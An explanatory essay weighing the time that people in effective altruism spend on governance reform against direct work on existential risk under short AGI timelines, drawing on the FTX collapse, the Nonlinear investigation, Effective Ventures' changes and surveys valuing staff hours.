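# Time spent reforming a movement instead of pursuing its mission, under short AGI timelines

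## What reform work is, and how it came to compete with work on existential risk

Reform work is time spent changing how a movement and its organisations govern themselves, hire, raise money and answer for their conduct. It includes arguing for such changes and investigating misconduct. Direct work is time spent on the movement's core mission. For people who want to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), direct work is mostly research, policy and engineering. The same person can often do either, but can't spend the same hour on both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who think it may be only a few years away face a harder choice, because a reform would have less time to produce enough benefit to justify the hours spent on it.

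Much of the written argument about this choice comes from effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then act on what they find. It grew in the late 2000s out of several separate communities. GiveWell, which two hedge-fund analysts started in 2007, evaluates charities. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. In 2011 the latter two set up an umbrella body and chose its name, the Centre for Effective Altruism, by vote. The movement's money comes from a small number of donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025.

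The communities that converged on effective altruism were concerned with AI early on. They included the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which studied AI safety, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risk. The movement already held that everyone's well-being counts equally wherever they live, and the same reasoning can be extended to people who are not yet born, of whom there may be a great many. On that view, which its supporters call longtermism, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction is worth a lot. By early 2023, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes went mostly to work on AI and engineered pandemics. Other parts of the movement kept working on global health or farm animals. For someone who distributes bednets, the arrival date of AGI may have little bearing on whether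 a charity's board needs new members.

### What counts as reform

Four kinds of reform come up often. One is changing who sits on a charity's board, the group of people who are legally responsible for the charity and can dismiss its chief executive. Reformers may want to add outsiders, or to stop one person from sitting on the boards of several organisations that fund or advise each other.

Conflict-of-interest policies tell decision-makers which personal ties they must disclose and when they must stand aside. *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, a forum thread from January 2023, gives the example that a person who reviews grant applications should not review one from a housemate. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the movement, had already published disclosures showing that several of its grants went to housemates and personal friends of the people awarding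 them.

A whistleblowing channel lets staff report wrongdoing to somebody other than the manager they are complaining about, ideally with some protection for their job or grant. Unlike these reforms, an investigation looks back at what happened in a particular case and who knew about it. *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) asked for outside advice on reforms, and listed boards, conflict-of-interest policies and whistleblowing systems. It stated that it did not aim to produce a retrospective on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose failure had prompted much of the interest in reform.

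A fair test of whether something is reform work is whether the rules or the holders of power will be different afterwards. Reform work is easy to confuse with movement growth, which means recruiting members, running conferences and student groups, and finding donors, and which can leave every rule as it was. Ordinary management also leaves the rules alone. A director who fills a vacancy, approves a budget or deals with a poor performer is using powers that the organisation already gives her. If she proposes that large payments, which she now approves alone, should need the board's approval, she is doing reform work. Some cases are borderline, such as hiring a new finance officer who may end up changing who answers to whom.

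### FTX and *Doing EA Better*

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had pledged a large part of his fortune to charity and become one of effective altruism's main funders. One of his philanthropic arms, the FTX Future Fund, supported work on AI safety and biosecurity. According to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), FTX announced in March 2022 that it would give $1 billion through the Fund, at $100 million a year.

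That plan lasted about eight months. In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that the balance sheet of FTX's sister company, the trading firm Alameda Research, leaned heavily on a token that FTX itself had issued. DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns* (2022) describes what followed as the digital-currency equivalent of a bank run, and a rescue by a larger rival fell through. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter, which said the Fund would be unable to honour many committed grants. The next morning FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). The filing covered more than 130 entities, and InvestmentNews' *FTX files for bankruptcy; Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO* reports that Alameda alone had liabilities of at least $10 billion. The collapse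 also damaged the movement in ways unrelated to the missing grants.

In January 2023, *Doing EA Better*, an essay of over 20,000 words, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. About ten people wrote it anonymously, and most of them worked on existential risk. Nobody paid them for the writing, although most lived on precarious grants or savings.

Some of the group had worried about the movement since 2017. The conversations behind the essay took place in the summer of 2022, and most of the text was written before FTX collapsed. The collapse changed how readers saw such criticism. The group cites an entry to a criticism contest that had warned, a few months earlier, about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career, and the entry won nothing.

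The group sorted its complaints into three categories. One, epistemics, covers how the community forms its beliefs. The group says effective altruists are too alike in background and too ready to defer to prominent figures. It also says they welcome small technical criticisms but resist those that question basic assumptions or powerful people. The group also criticizes the Forum's voting system, which gives some users' votes ten or even sixteen times the weight of others'.

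Critics of the movement's expertise and rigour complain that members treat seniority as if it were knowledge, rely on blog posts where peer-reviewed research exists, and ignore whole disciplines. For instance, researchers in disaster risk reduction stopped analysing hazards one at a time decades ago and began studying what makes people vulnerable, but effective altruists still tend to analyse AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change separately.

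Governance and power is the heading closest to reform work in the ordinary sense. The group argues that a very small number of people control most of the money and sit on the boards of most major institutions, and that members cannot hold them to account. Its main example is an attempt by William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. The deal would have put a large sum that might have gone to the movement's projects into a social network, with little or no wider discussion.

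The essay ends with a list of suggested reforms, many with deadlines. It says institutions should set up whistleblower protection within six months, with legal, financial and social support for people who come forward. The big funding bodies should split into smaller independent ones within three years. Funding decisions should be collective within five years, starting with experiments on small pots of money. The group took this plan from the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer. The group calls the dates rough estimates, and its members did not all agree with every point.

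Much of the list is a way of doing direct work better, not reform work. Reading more widely, or checking a claim against peer-reviewed studies, may improve the next paper a researcher writes. But somebody has to take time away from research or other work to design the governance proposals and argue for them.

The governance proposals can also be judged separately. Another forum post from the same weeks, *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, uses the phrase "moderate reform" for changes that would make effective altruism a better version of itself without radically reorganising it. Whistleblower protection plausibly fits that description, but collective control of funding probably does not, and it drew some of the sharpest replies. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* describes large-scale democratic control as "at best confused and at worst highly destructive".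 John Halstead, replying beneath *Doing EA Better*, asked who would get to vote. He argued that with roughly $10 billion at stake, people with no previous interest in the movement would want a say, that refusing them would be undemocratic, and that spending on AI, pandemics and farm animals would fall close to zero. This is a serious objection to letting a membership decide funding, but it doesn't apply to a rule about housemates.

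### Opportunity cost, counterfactuals and timelines

The opportunity cost of an hour is the value of the best thing a person would otherwise have done with it. A plumber who spends Saturday mending her own kitchen tap saves a call-out fee but loses a day's paid work, so she is worse off if the work would have earned more than the fee. Only the best alternative counts, not the sum of all of them, and it has to be something she would really have done. A plumber with no customers that Saturday gives up very little. Similarly, a researcher who spends a week drafting a conflict-of-interest policy gives up a week of research if she would otherwise have done research, but much less if she would have spent the week reading arguments about FTX.

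A counterfactual is what would have happened without the action, including whether someone else would have done it. If a driver stops to report a tree that has fallen across the road, but six drivers before him have already called the council, his call is well-meant but changes nothing. For reform work, one has to ask both what the researcher would otherwise have done with her week and whether the policy would have come about without her, but people tend to forget one of these questions.

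A person's AGI timelines are their probability distribution over the date when AI will match or exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some forecasters instead use the threshold of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation drastically. A tenant deciding whether to fit a new kitchen at her own expense faces similar uncertainty about when her landlord will sell. She may think there is a one in five chance of a sale within a year and an even chance within four, and she needs that whole spread, more than any single best guess, to make her decision. "Short" timelines now usually means AGI within about five years, though forecasters disagree widely on how likely that is.

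According to *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, beliefs about AGI timelines bear on whether a person should seek influence over AI now or build skills for later, and on whether a policy plan that takes decades deserves serious thought. They matter to reformers too, as the deadlines in *Doing EA Better* show. Protecting whistleblowers within six months would have been useful on almost any timeline. Collective funding decisions were due within five years, around the start of 2028. If AGI came by then, funders might already have made most of the decisions that mattered.

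### The dispute

People who oppose spending time on reform point out that those who took lower salaries to work on AI safety did so to make a catastrophe less likely, and on this view a well-run charity is valuable only as far as it helps with that. If AGI is near, research and policy work is urgent, and rules about boards can perhaps wait. Halstead also doubted how useful the time would be, writing that people had mainly used the collapse to argue for things "completely unrelated to FTX". The movement may also matter less to the mission than it once did. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people, given the rapid progress in AI and the rise of the AI safety movement, now regard effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade. If they are right, reform would improve institutions that matter less and less. The essay itself argues instead that the movement should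 expand its work to neglected problems such as AI welfare and the concentration of power, which would presumably give its institutions more to do.

Reformers answer that a badly run movement will fail at its mission. Their best evidence is financial. Projects on existential risk depended on a few fortunes from technology and cryptocurrency, and when one of those fortunes collapsed within days, grants for direct work were lost too. Better research by the grantees would not have prevented this. Reformers also argue that when a few funders who know each other well pay for most of the work, a researcher who sees a serious mistake has reason to keep quiet, so mistakes about AI, like mistakes about donors, might go uncorrected. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes largely from anonymous people, though one would expect them to stay anonymous if they were right.

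A third argument comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Doing EA Better* quotes with approval. He noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund foresaw the threat to the fund itself, and questioned why the same circle should be trusted to foresee threats to humanity. Halstead called this daft. He pointed out that "existential risk" means different things in the two cases, and that people had put vastly more hours into studying human extinction than into studying FTX's solvency. Another commenter held that failing to notice something so close to home should still lower one's confidence. Halstead seems right about the inference to AI research, since specialists in machine learning had no particular reason to audit a donor. But this leaves open whether somebody should have been auditing donors, which is a question about governance.

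Part of the reformers' case does not depend on results. They hold that preventing human extinction is a communal project with billions of stakeholders, and that a small unelected circle should not run it from the top down, however good its intentions. Someone who accepts this will not abandon it merely because a calculation shows that the hours spent on reform would do more good if spent on existential risk.

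On everything else, the two camps largely agree that reform should be judged by what the movement achieves, but they disagree about how much a given reform would add and whose time it would take. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* addresses the worry about distraction, "especially to the extent you think AGI is near at hand". Its author, a newcomer with a full-time job outside the movement, would leave each person to weigh reform "against the counterfactual use of their time", and finds some reassurance in a community opinion poll in which supporters of reform appeared somewhat less drawn to longtermism than members in general. If so, many of the hours spent on reform would come from people who were not going to spend them on AI anyway. That was not true of most of the ten or so people who wrote the 20,000 words of *Doing EA Better* unpaid.

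## What reform work costs: the hours, and what they would otherwise have done

*Doing EA Better* took about ten people many unpaid hours to write, and its readers spent time on it too. At 250 words a minute, its 20,000 words take 80 minutes to read. If 500 people read the whole essay, they spent about 670 hours in total, not counting any time spent writing replies or changing rules. An estimate of the time a reform takes therefore depends a good deal on whose hours it includes.

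### Whose hours to count

The most visible time spent on reform is the reformer's own, which goes to interviews, reading, drafting and persuasion, and can be added up by anyone who keeps a diary. People who have to respond also spend time. A board that receives a complaint about its membership has to meet, perhaps take legal advice, and write an answer, and somebody accused of misconduct may drop everything else for weeks. Readers and commenters each spend much less, but there may be thousands of them.

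If the reform goes ahead, someone has to implement it by drafting forms, changing contracts and training staff. After that comes upkeep, the time the reform continues to take from everyone bound by it. Upkeep is easy to miss because each person spends only a little time on it at once. For example, a disclosure rule that takes 100 people half an hour each per month uses 600 hours a year, nearly twice what the reformer spent if she drafted the rule in two months of full-time work. A good rule also saves time, for example by sparing staff from arguing each case from scratch, and those savings should be subtracted from the total.

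Adding up hours only goes so far, because an hour of a chief executive's time and an hour of an idle commenter's would have gone to very different things. Let h₁ be the number of hours that the first person spends, and v₁ the value per hour of what she would otherwise have done, and so on for everyone affected. The cost of the reform is then

C = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Reformers and investigators have published figures for some of the hours they spent. Hardly anyone has published an estimate of what those hours would have been worth if spent on other work, and most disagreements about how much is lost to reform work are about that value.

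### Two months on reform proposals

After FTX collapsed, Julia Wise, who worked on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, organized a project to sort through the many proposals for reform and recommend the most promising. She worked mainly with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy, and about a dozen other people gave input. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) estimate that the project took roughly two person-months, most of it Wise's time.

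She interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including board members, current and former leaders of organisations, and specialists in subjects such as whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly every Forum post and comment about reform from the previous year. Donald separately compiled for Open Philanthropy a long list of ideas from the Forum.

The project mainly produced advice. The team wrote privately to specific organisations about who should sit on their boards, drafted guidance on conflicts of interest for grantmakers, and collected lessons from staff and board members at organisations whose leadership had gone seriously wrong. *2023 project on reforms in EA*, which collects the outputs, also includes a resource on whistleblowing and other ways to escalate concerns, and a list of possible further projects.

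Two person-months is about 320 hours, but that excludes the time other people spent. If each interview lasted an hour, the interviewees gave 20 hours, and several of them ran organisations or had done so. The dozen advisers gave time too. Advice also takes longer to follow than to write. A grantmaker who adopts the guidance on conflicts of interest has to fit it to her own organisation, explain it to her reviewers and apply it in every round, and the two months include none of those hours. But both of the large organisations that received advice about their boards were already reviewing those boards, so they would have spent much of that time anyway.

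Two months was not long enough to carry out the larger ideas. Wise and colleagues wanted more capacity to investigate people and organisations, risk management shared across the movement, and better help with staffing and legal questions. They also wanted a comprehensive investigation of the links between FTX and effective altruism, which nobody was carrying out as far as they knew. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had commissioned its own investigation, but with a narrower scope, and had not promised to publish the results.

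The team spent much of the two months finding out what not to recommend. Few proposals looked like "clear wins", and thoughtful people often disagreed about whether an idea was promising or would do net harm. The team also regretted first calling the project the "EA reform taskforce", because the name made it sound more official and complete than it was. They hoped the name had not discouraged others from doing similar work, a loss that the team's own hours would not include.

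In comments on the version that Julia Wise posted on the Forum, Gooen was unsure how enthusiastic people with real authority were about all this. He wrote that many prominent longtermists were concentrating on direct projects, "especially with the intensity around AI now". A full FTX investigation would have needed many hours from those same people, both to serve as witnesses and to act on its findings. The two months that Wise and her collaborators spent probably took less time away from direct work.

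### The Nonlinear investigation

Ben Pace works at Lightcone, an organisation concerned with AI risk. In 2023 he investigated Nonlinear, a small organisation within the movement that ran and incubated projects, after hearing that two former employees had had bad experiences there. He published their complaints, which Nonlinear disputes, on 6 September in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023). Both sides wrote about how much time the case took, and those figures can be examined without deciding who was right.

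In the post itself, Pace described "a 100-200 hour investigation", including more than 30 hours of calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt professionally with Nonlinear's founders. In a follow-up some days later, he gave a figure of about 320 hours, or two months of work spread over six months. Both figures describe work he had already finished, but the larger one seems to count more of it. It runs until he was confident of the basic facts and the two former employees were comfortable with publication. He had finished a first draft by 15 June and received the employees' written consent eleven weeks after that. Only about 40 per cent of the draft's content overlapped with the final post.

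Pace's hours were also only part of the time Lightcone spent. A colleague later said that, in retrospect, staff seemed to have spent somewhat over 1,000 hours in total. Others on the team had spent about as much time as Pace, and two or three outside collaborators had worked alongside him for several weeks. Nobody had tracked the time in detail, but this reconstruction suggests that the figure in the original post covered between a tenth and a fifth of the work.

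Answering the criticism also took time. Within days, Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims. In an early update, it wrote that its team was "working full-time" on preparing evidence, and that rebutting one claim of a few sentences had taken hours because they had to find old conversations, add context and anonymize people. The full reply came out on 12 December. It took about 520 hours if one person worked on it full-time for those three months, or 340 if each disputed claim took four hours. Either way, the reply probably took at least as much time as Pace had spent.

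That reply had an appendix of around 200 pages. Nonlinear called the affair a "staggering misallocation of the community's time", and complained that an accusation takes much less time to make than to refute. This is often true, but long rebuttals also take up readers' time. At 400 words a page, the appendix would take more than five hours to read. In the forum comments collected as *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace said he was investigating only the two or three claims that most contradicted his post, partly to minimise "public attention costs".

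He did not want to do another investigation. He wrote that he had worked on this one for far too long, and that he probably would not have started if he had known how much work it would be. Once he had started, he could not share what he knew without finishing, and he did not want to let the two former employees down. A plan ought to allow for how hard it is to stop an investigation partway. Someone drafting a policy on boards can abandon it after 50 hours with little harm to anyone, but it is much harder for an investigator to walk away from people who have already told her, in confidence, things they were afraid to say.

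Pace stopped investigating because he believed that civilisation was "hurtling toward extinction" through the development of AI, and he hoped to do something about that instead. But he guessed that it would be worthwhile for someone at Lightcone to do such investigations full-time if somebody paid Lightcone around $800,000 a year.

Nonlinear used this price to estimate the cost of the work already done. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so $800,000 a year is $400 an hour, and 320 hours at that rate cost $128,000. Nonlinear rounded this to about $130,000 and described it as money from Lightcone's donors. A commenter on the Forum objected that the price someone offers to do a job for isn't his current wage.

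The commenter is right about the donors, who had paid Pace's salary for two months, surely much less than $130,000. But a salary isn't an opportunity cost. The sum that would leave Lightcone content to lose a person for a whole year is closer to an opportunity cost, although Pace's figure was a guess and presumably also reflected how little he wanted to do the work. So $130,000 is poorly labelled and probably too high, but it isn't absurd as an estimate of what Lightcone gave up.

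Nonlinear went further and suggested that the lost productivity, including its own time and all the comments, might run to millions of dollars, which is harder to believe. At $100 an hour, $2 million is 20,000 hours. Subtracting about 1,000 hours for Lightcone and several hundred for Nonlinear leaves more than 18,000 for everyone else. That is about four hours each from 4,500 people, all of whom would otherwise have had to be doing something worth $100 an hour. Nonlinear did allow that the time could have been well spent if the accusations had been true, but that affects the benefit of the investigation rather than the amount of productivity lost.

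The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism had already concluded that it could rarely work this way. Chana, a manager on the team, acknowledged that it rarely publishes its findings and said one main reason is that public write-ups take a lot of time. A commenter in the same discussion noted that the team had handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm in twelve months around 2021. At 320 hours each, those cases would have taken about 6,100 hours, or roughly three people working full-time for the year. At 1,000 hours each, they would have taken between nine and ten people. Most cases are no doubt simpler than Nonlinear was. Private advice takes far less time, but outsiders can't check it, and Chana conceded that the team often can't correct inaccurate accounts that circulate.

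### Directors' estimates from progressive organisations

*Elephant in the Zoom* (The Intercept, 2022) collects testimony from American progressive groups about what happens when an internal dispute takes over a whole organisation, which neither of these cases shows. The journalist Ryan Grim interviewed more than a dozen current and former executive directors, most of them anonymously, about the conflicts over race, gender, power and management that had spread through advocacy groups since 2016.

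One former director said he had spent 90 to 95 per cent of his last nine months on internal strife, compared with 25 to 30 per cent at most before that. He said his deputies had spent a similar share. Nine months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,560 hours, so on his figures the increase was roughly 1,000 hours for him alone. That is about as many hours as Lightcone's staff and collaborators put into the entire Nonlinear investigation.

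Grim describes how the hours multiply. Staff respond to an incident, and managers answer with a memo or a meeting, which causes fresh offence and draws more people in. At the Guttmacher Institute, which does research on abortion rights, complaints after a staff meeting in June 2020 led to an investigation involving the human resources department, the board and outside lawyers. Many staff were unsatisfied with the findings, and the conflict was still going two years later. Anyone estimating the hours at the time of the first complaint would have missed nearly all of them.

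It is less certain how people would otherwise have used the time. An anonymous congressional aide told The Intercept that the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had stopped engaging seriously at a critical point in the negotiations over Build Back Better, President Biden's social and climate bill. If so, losing those hours did unusual harm, because the group could not make them up after the vote. But a former director thought that people had turned on their own workplaces because larger change felt out of reach, and they could get a manager fired even if they couldn't end racism. If he was right, people would not have used some of the time very productively anyway, and less was lost than the directors supposed.

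These are anecdotes. Nobody measured the hours, and the most striking figures come from one man's memory of a job he had left. Staff were complaining about many of the directors, who therefore had a reason to regard the time as wasted. "Internal strife" also covers disputes about poor performance that had little to do with changing any rule. Grim writes that the reckoning was in many ways long overdue, and one director admitted that progressive organisations were badly run. *Breaking the Social Justice "Doom Loop"*, published by The Connector, recounts the heated argument that the article set off. The article is reasonable evidence that internal conflict can consume most of a leader's working week, but not that it usually does.

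### What an hour is worth

Estimating what is lost when someone spends hours on reform requires knowing how much worse things go without her usual work. That depends partly on how replaceable she is. If a colleague has time to do the work nearly as well, little is lost.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, published its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* in January 2025. The survey went to 25 people, mostly from organisations that build or fund effective altruism and not from AI safety research groups. It asked them to imagine a typical round of hiring and say how much money would make them indifferent between their first- and second-choice candidates, and between filling the job and leaving it empty. It also asked how much money the whole movement would need to receive to make up for not gaining a person with the same lifetime potential as the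 hire. The average answers were as follows.

| What respondents valued | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the job instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A comparable person joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Which row to use depends on the decision. If a researcher leaves for good to work on governance, her employer will hire someone else, so the loss is closer to the difference between the employer's first and second choices for the job. Nobody will replace her if she takes two months away to write a policy, so the second row fits that case better. Even that row may overstate the loss, since she and her colleagues will usually drop her least important tasks first. The last row covers a lifetime of work and has little bearing on a couple of months.

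The questions didn't include how long the hire would stay. If the hire stays three years and works 1,800 hours a year, filling the job is worth about $50 an hour for a junior employee and $270 for a senior one. Getting the first choice instead of the second is worth only $16 and $84 an hour. At the rates for filling a job, Pace's 320 hours would have cost between $16,000 and $86,000, so Nonlinear's estimate is higher than even the senior figure.

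The survey supports only a rough range. It had just 25 respondents, their answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 or more, and a few very high answers raise the averages. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some told Rethink Priorities that these questions were particularly hard to understand. It is also unclear whether respondents subtracted the salary an employer saves when a job stays empty. If a reformer's own manager gives her a different estimate, that estimate is probably the better guide.

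Earlier surveys produced higher numbers, over $1 million for a junior employee and over $7 million for a senior one, but they asked instead about losing a current employee for three years in which she could not work for anyone else. An older forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*, explains why such figures overstate the value of hiring one more person. Organisations were valuing people who had already worked out well. A new employee has to be found, selected, trained and trusted, which takes senior staff time, and she may not work out.

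An organisation that moves an experienced employee to reform work has already found and trained that person, so it gives up the full value of someone it knows to be good. Hiring a newcomer for the reform work avoids this, but the search and training take senior staff's time. The figures still warrant some scepticism, because one person who had discussed them with leaders of these organisations reported that the leaders tended to lower their numbers or add caveats when pressed.

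Time can also be valued in units other than money. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* covers a questionnaire that listed a year's funding for one person alongside changes in the world, such as a five-point improvement in a big company's attitude to safety. Such comparisons are closer to what people working on existential risk care about, because they relate a year of someone's work to an outcome instead of a budget. But they are hard to make, and a commenter pointed out that both of these items had many missing answers.

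Comparative advantage matters as well as replaceability. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others would by doing it, even if others would do it better. Suppose a researcher could write a conflict-of-interest policy in 20 hours and an operations manager would need 40. If the researcher's time is worth $250 an hour in her usual work and the manager's is worth $60, the policy would take $5,000 of the researcher's time or $2,400 of the manager's, so the manager should write it even though she is slower.

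Reform work often falls to people whose time is especially valuable. Respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey rated leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 out of 7 when asked which skills would be most valuable to recruit over the next five years, and they also rated management highly. Restructuring a board or setting up a complaints channel takes much the same skills. So a reform that uses no researchers can still slow the movement's other work if it occupies the few people able to run an organisation.

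Salary is an unreliable measure of what these hours are worth. In a competitive business, pay has some connection to what an employee brings in, because a rival can offer her more. A charity that tries to prevent extinction has no revenue from doing so, and many of its staff accept less than they could earn elsewhere. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the median respondent valued senior staff at four to five times as much as junior staff, and the gap in pay is probably smaller than that at many of these organisations. The Center for AI Safety, in its cost-effectiveness estimates, counts a research engineer as one tenth of a research scientist, but probably nobody pays them in that proportion. Salary is still useful as a rough minimum, since an organisation presumably expects at least that much value from an employee, or it would spend the money on something else.

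All of these methods assume that the hour would otherwise have gone to work, but often it wouldn't have. Wise's job was to deal with problems in the community, so the two months she and her collaborators put in mostly displaced similar work, and very little AI research. Pace's investigation took paid staff time from an organisation that wanted to reduce AI risk. Most people who commented on it would probably have been reading something else on the Forum.

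Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on a dispute about governance. If three of those hours would have gone to research worth $250 an hour and the other seven to browsing in the evening, the loss to research is $750, not $2,500. The seven hours still matter to her, and losing them can also affect her work. If she argues online until one in the morning, she will get less done the next day and may keep thinking about the argument when she should be thinking about her research. She can estimate the split fairly well from what she did on her last few free evenings, which is likely to be a better guide than what she hopes she would have done.

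## What a reform can gain, and how likely it is to work

Reformers usually describe what a rule would achieve if everybody followed it. Many rules never get that far, so an estimate of the gain has to allow for the ways in which a proposal can fail. Let a be the probability that the organisations concerned adopt the reform, and w the probability that it works once they have. Let e be the benefit per person per year if it works, n the number of people it affects, and t the number of years it lasts. The expected gain is then

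G = a × w × e × n × t

The benefit of a reform is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a charity would have adopted the same procedure a year later anyway, t is one year, even if the procedure stays in force for twenty.

Suppose someone proposes a better complaints procedure for a few organisations with 60 staff between them. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they will adopt it and a 50 per cent chance that it will then work. If it works, she expects each employee to spend five fewer hours a year on unresolved arguments for four years. That would save 1,200 hours in total, but with a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected saving is only 240 hours.

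Errors compound when she multiplies the factors, so if she has overestimated each of the five by 50%, her answer is more than seven times too high. The factors also depend on one another. For example, organisations will more readily accept a procedure that leaves the final decision with the chief executive, but it will do little for anyone whose complaint is about the chief executive. So she should estimate w for the version that the organisations would adopt, which may be weaker than the one she drafted.

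If a reform is meant to prevent a rare disaster, the calculation replaces e × n with the yearly probability of the disaster, times the loss it would cause, times the share of such disasters the reform would stop if it works. With a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $50 million, a working reform that stops one disaster in ten is worth $100,000 a year. Such a reform will seem to have done nothing in nearly every year, so it is hard to evaluate even afterwards.

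### Preventing another disaster

The movement could not have prevented much of what it lost when FTX collapsed, because no rule at the charities receiving the Future Fund's grants would have made FTX solvent. But better governance could have reduced the damage from relying on FTX.

Effective Ventures relied heavily on donations from FTX. It consists of two charities, one British and one American, which by November 2022 housed around a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours. BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues* reports that Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $26.8 million in donations to FTX's bankruptcy estate. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) puts the legal fees for an investigation by the law firm Mintz and related work at over $750,000, not counting staff time. The repayment overstates the loss, since Effective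 Ventures would never have had the money if it had refused the donations. The real loss was the work it had planned around the money and the months that managers and trustees spent dealing with the consequences.

Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, describes an organisation that had outgrown its controls. Its projects had a combined budget of over $100 million. Neither charity had a chief executive before the collapse, so volunteer boards made the major decisions. One in-house lawyer, who started in July 2022, covered all the projects that operated in the UK. Some projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were spending other funds that nobody had allocated to them.

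Effective Ventures has changed a good deal since then.

| Change after November 2022 | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|
| Chief executives for both charities, and more lawyers and finance staff | Decisions no longer have to wait for a board, but the American charity searched at length and failed to find a successor to Robinson |
| Complete turnover of both boards | New trustees have more operational experience; the boards lost people who remembered past crises |
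| Rules on budgets, reserves and promised money | Auditors had identified further improvements, which staff were still making in October 2024 |
| Background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 | At least one project decided not to approach a donor; Effective Ventures had not returned any donation because of the checks |
| Formal reporting of conflicts of interest, and new whistleblowing and misconduct policies | Hard to see from outside |
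| Closure of Effective Ventures, with each project becoming independent | One project's legal trouble should no longer reach the others |

Robinson thinks it unlikely that the new donor checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX. The checking service that Effective Ventures uses relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misbehaviour, and Bankman-Fried had a good reputation until the week FTX collapsed. Finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX's accounts, which a charity can hardly demand from a donor, so w is small for the purpose of catching such a fraud.

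The chance of success is much larger for a rule against spending promised money before it arrives, because the charity does not need to know whether the donor is a criminal. The rule would work equally well if an honest donor's cryptocurrency lost most of its value, which no background check would predict. Separating the projects similarly limits how far damage can spread, whatever caused it. Reforms of this kind seem more promising than those that depend on somebody spotting the next fraud.

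*Open board recruitment should be a norm* similarly argues that better governance would almost certainly have made the movement's scandals less harmful but might not have prevented them. "Almost certainly" is too strong, given how little the donor checks would have caught. The post also guesses that most of the movement's boards would score "amber" or "red" against ordinary governance standards. If so, there is plenty of room for improvement, but this is one person's impression, and nobody had audited the boards.

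Some insiders doubt that the changes are significant. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership…* objects to Effective Ventures calling its board changes "institutional reform", since one departing trustee, Rebecca Kagan, resigned because she thought reform was lacking. The turnover does show that the organisation could change who held power, which many reformers had doubted. But new trustees can repeat old mistakes, so the turnover is weaker evidence that the changes will work.

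The gain also depends on how often disasters happen. *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within…* argues that FTX was part of a long pattern of failures and oversights in the movement. If so, the yearly probability of a disaster is higher than counting FTX alone would suggest. Most of the other failures were far smaller, though, so combining the frequency of small failures with the harm from the largest would overstate the gain.

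Josh Morrison, who has worked on kidney donation and on recruiting volunteers for medical trials, would count a much larger loss. He thinks FTX probably would not have existed without the movement's institutions, which may therefore share responsibility for about $8 billion in damage from the fraud. On that view, a reform with even a 1 per cent chance of stopping the fraud would have been worth $80 million. But a movement can more easily decline to promote a donor than supervise his company, and a reform could only have stopped the fraud by changing what happened inside FTX, where no charity's board had any authority.

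### Better decisions about money and research

Governance can also improve ordinary decisions. A reviewer might step aside because a friend has applied, so that a better project gets the grant. A researcher who no longer fears for her funding might point out a mistake in a plan, leading her colleagues to drop it. Either could matter more over ten years than the occasional scandal, but there is very little evidence about how often they happen. Finding out would require comparing the grants a funder made before and after a reform, but AI safety has no agreed measure of which grants succeeded.

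Financial decisions are easier to judge because estimating their benefits doesn't require a long chain of guesses. Effective Ventures' boards now look more closely at the projects' budgets, and each project has to keep enough in reserve to survive a crisis. The benefits are modest, but a project that runs short should find out while it can still cut spending or raise more money.

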